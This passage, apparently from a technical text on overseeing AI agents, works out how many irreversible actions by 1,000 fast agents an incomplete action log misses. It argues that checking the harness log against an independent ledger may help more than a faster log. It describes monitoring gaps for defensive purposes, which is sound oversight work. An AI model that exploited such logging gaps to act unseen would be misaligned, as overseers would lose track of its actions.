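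The budget covers only actions that the log captures. If the log captures 99% of the irreversible actions by the 1,000 fast agents, it misses three a minute, or 4,320 a day, even if it never fails. With a 10-second window, the log would have to fail about 86 times a day to lose that many. Once the window is only a few seconds, an operator may gain more by comparing the harness's log with an independent record, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger, than by making the log faster.
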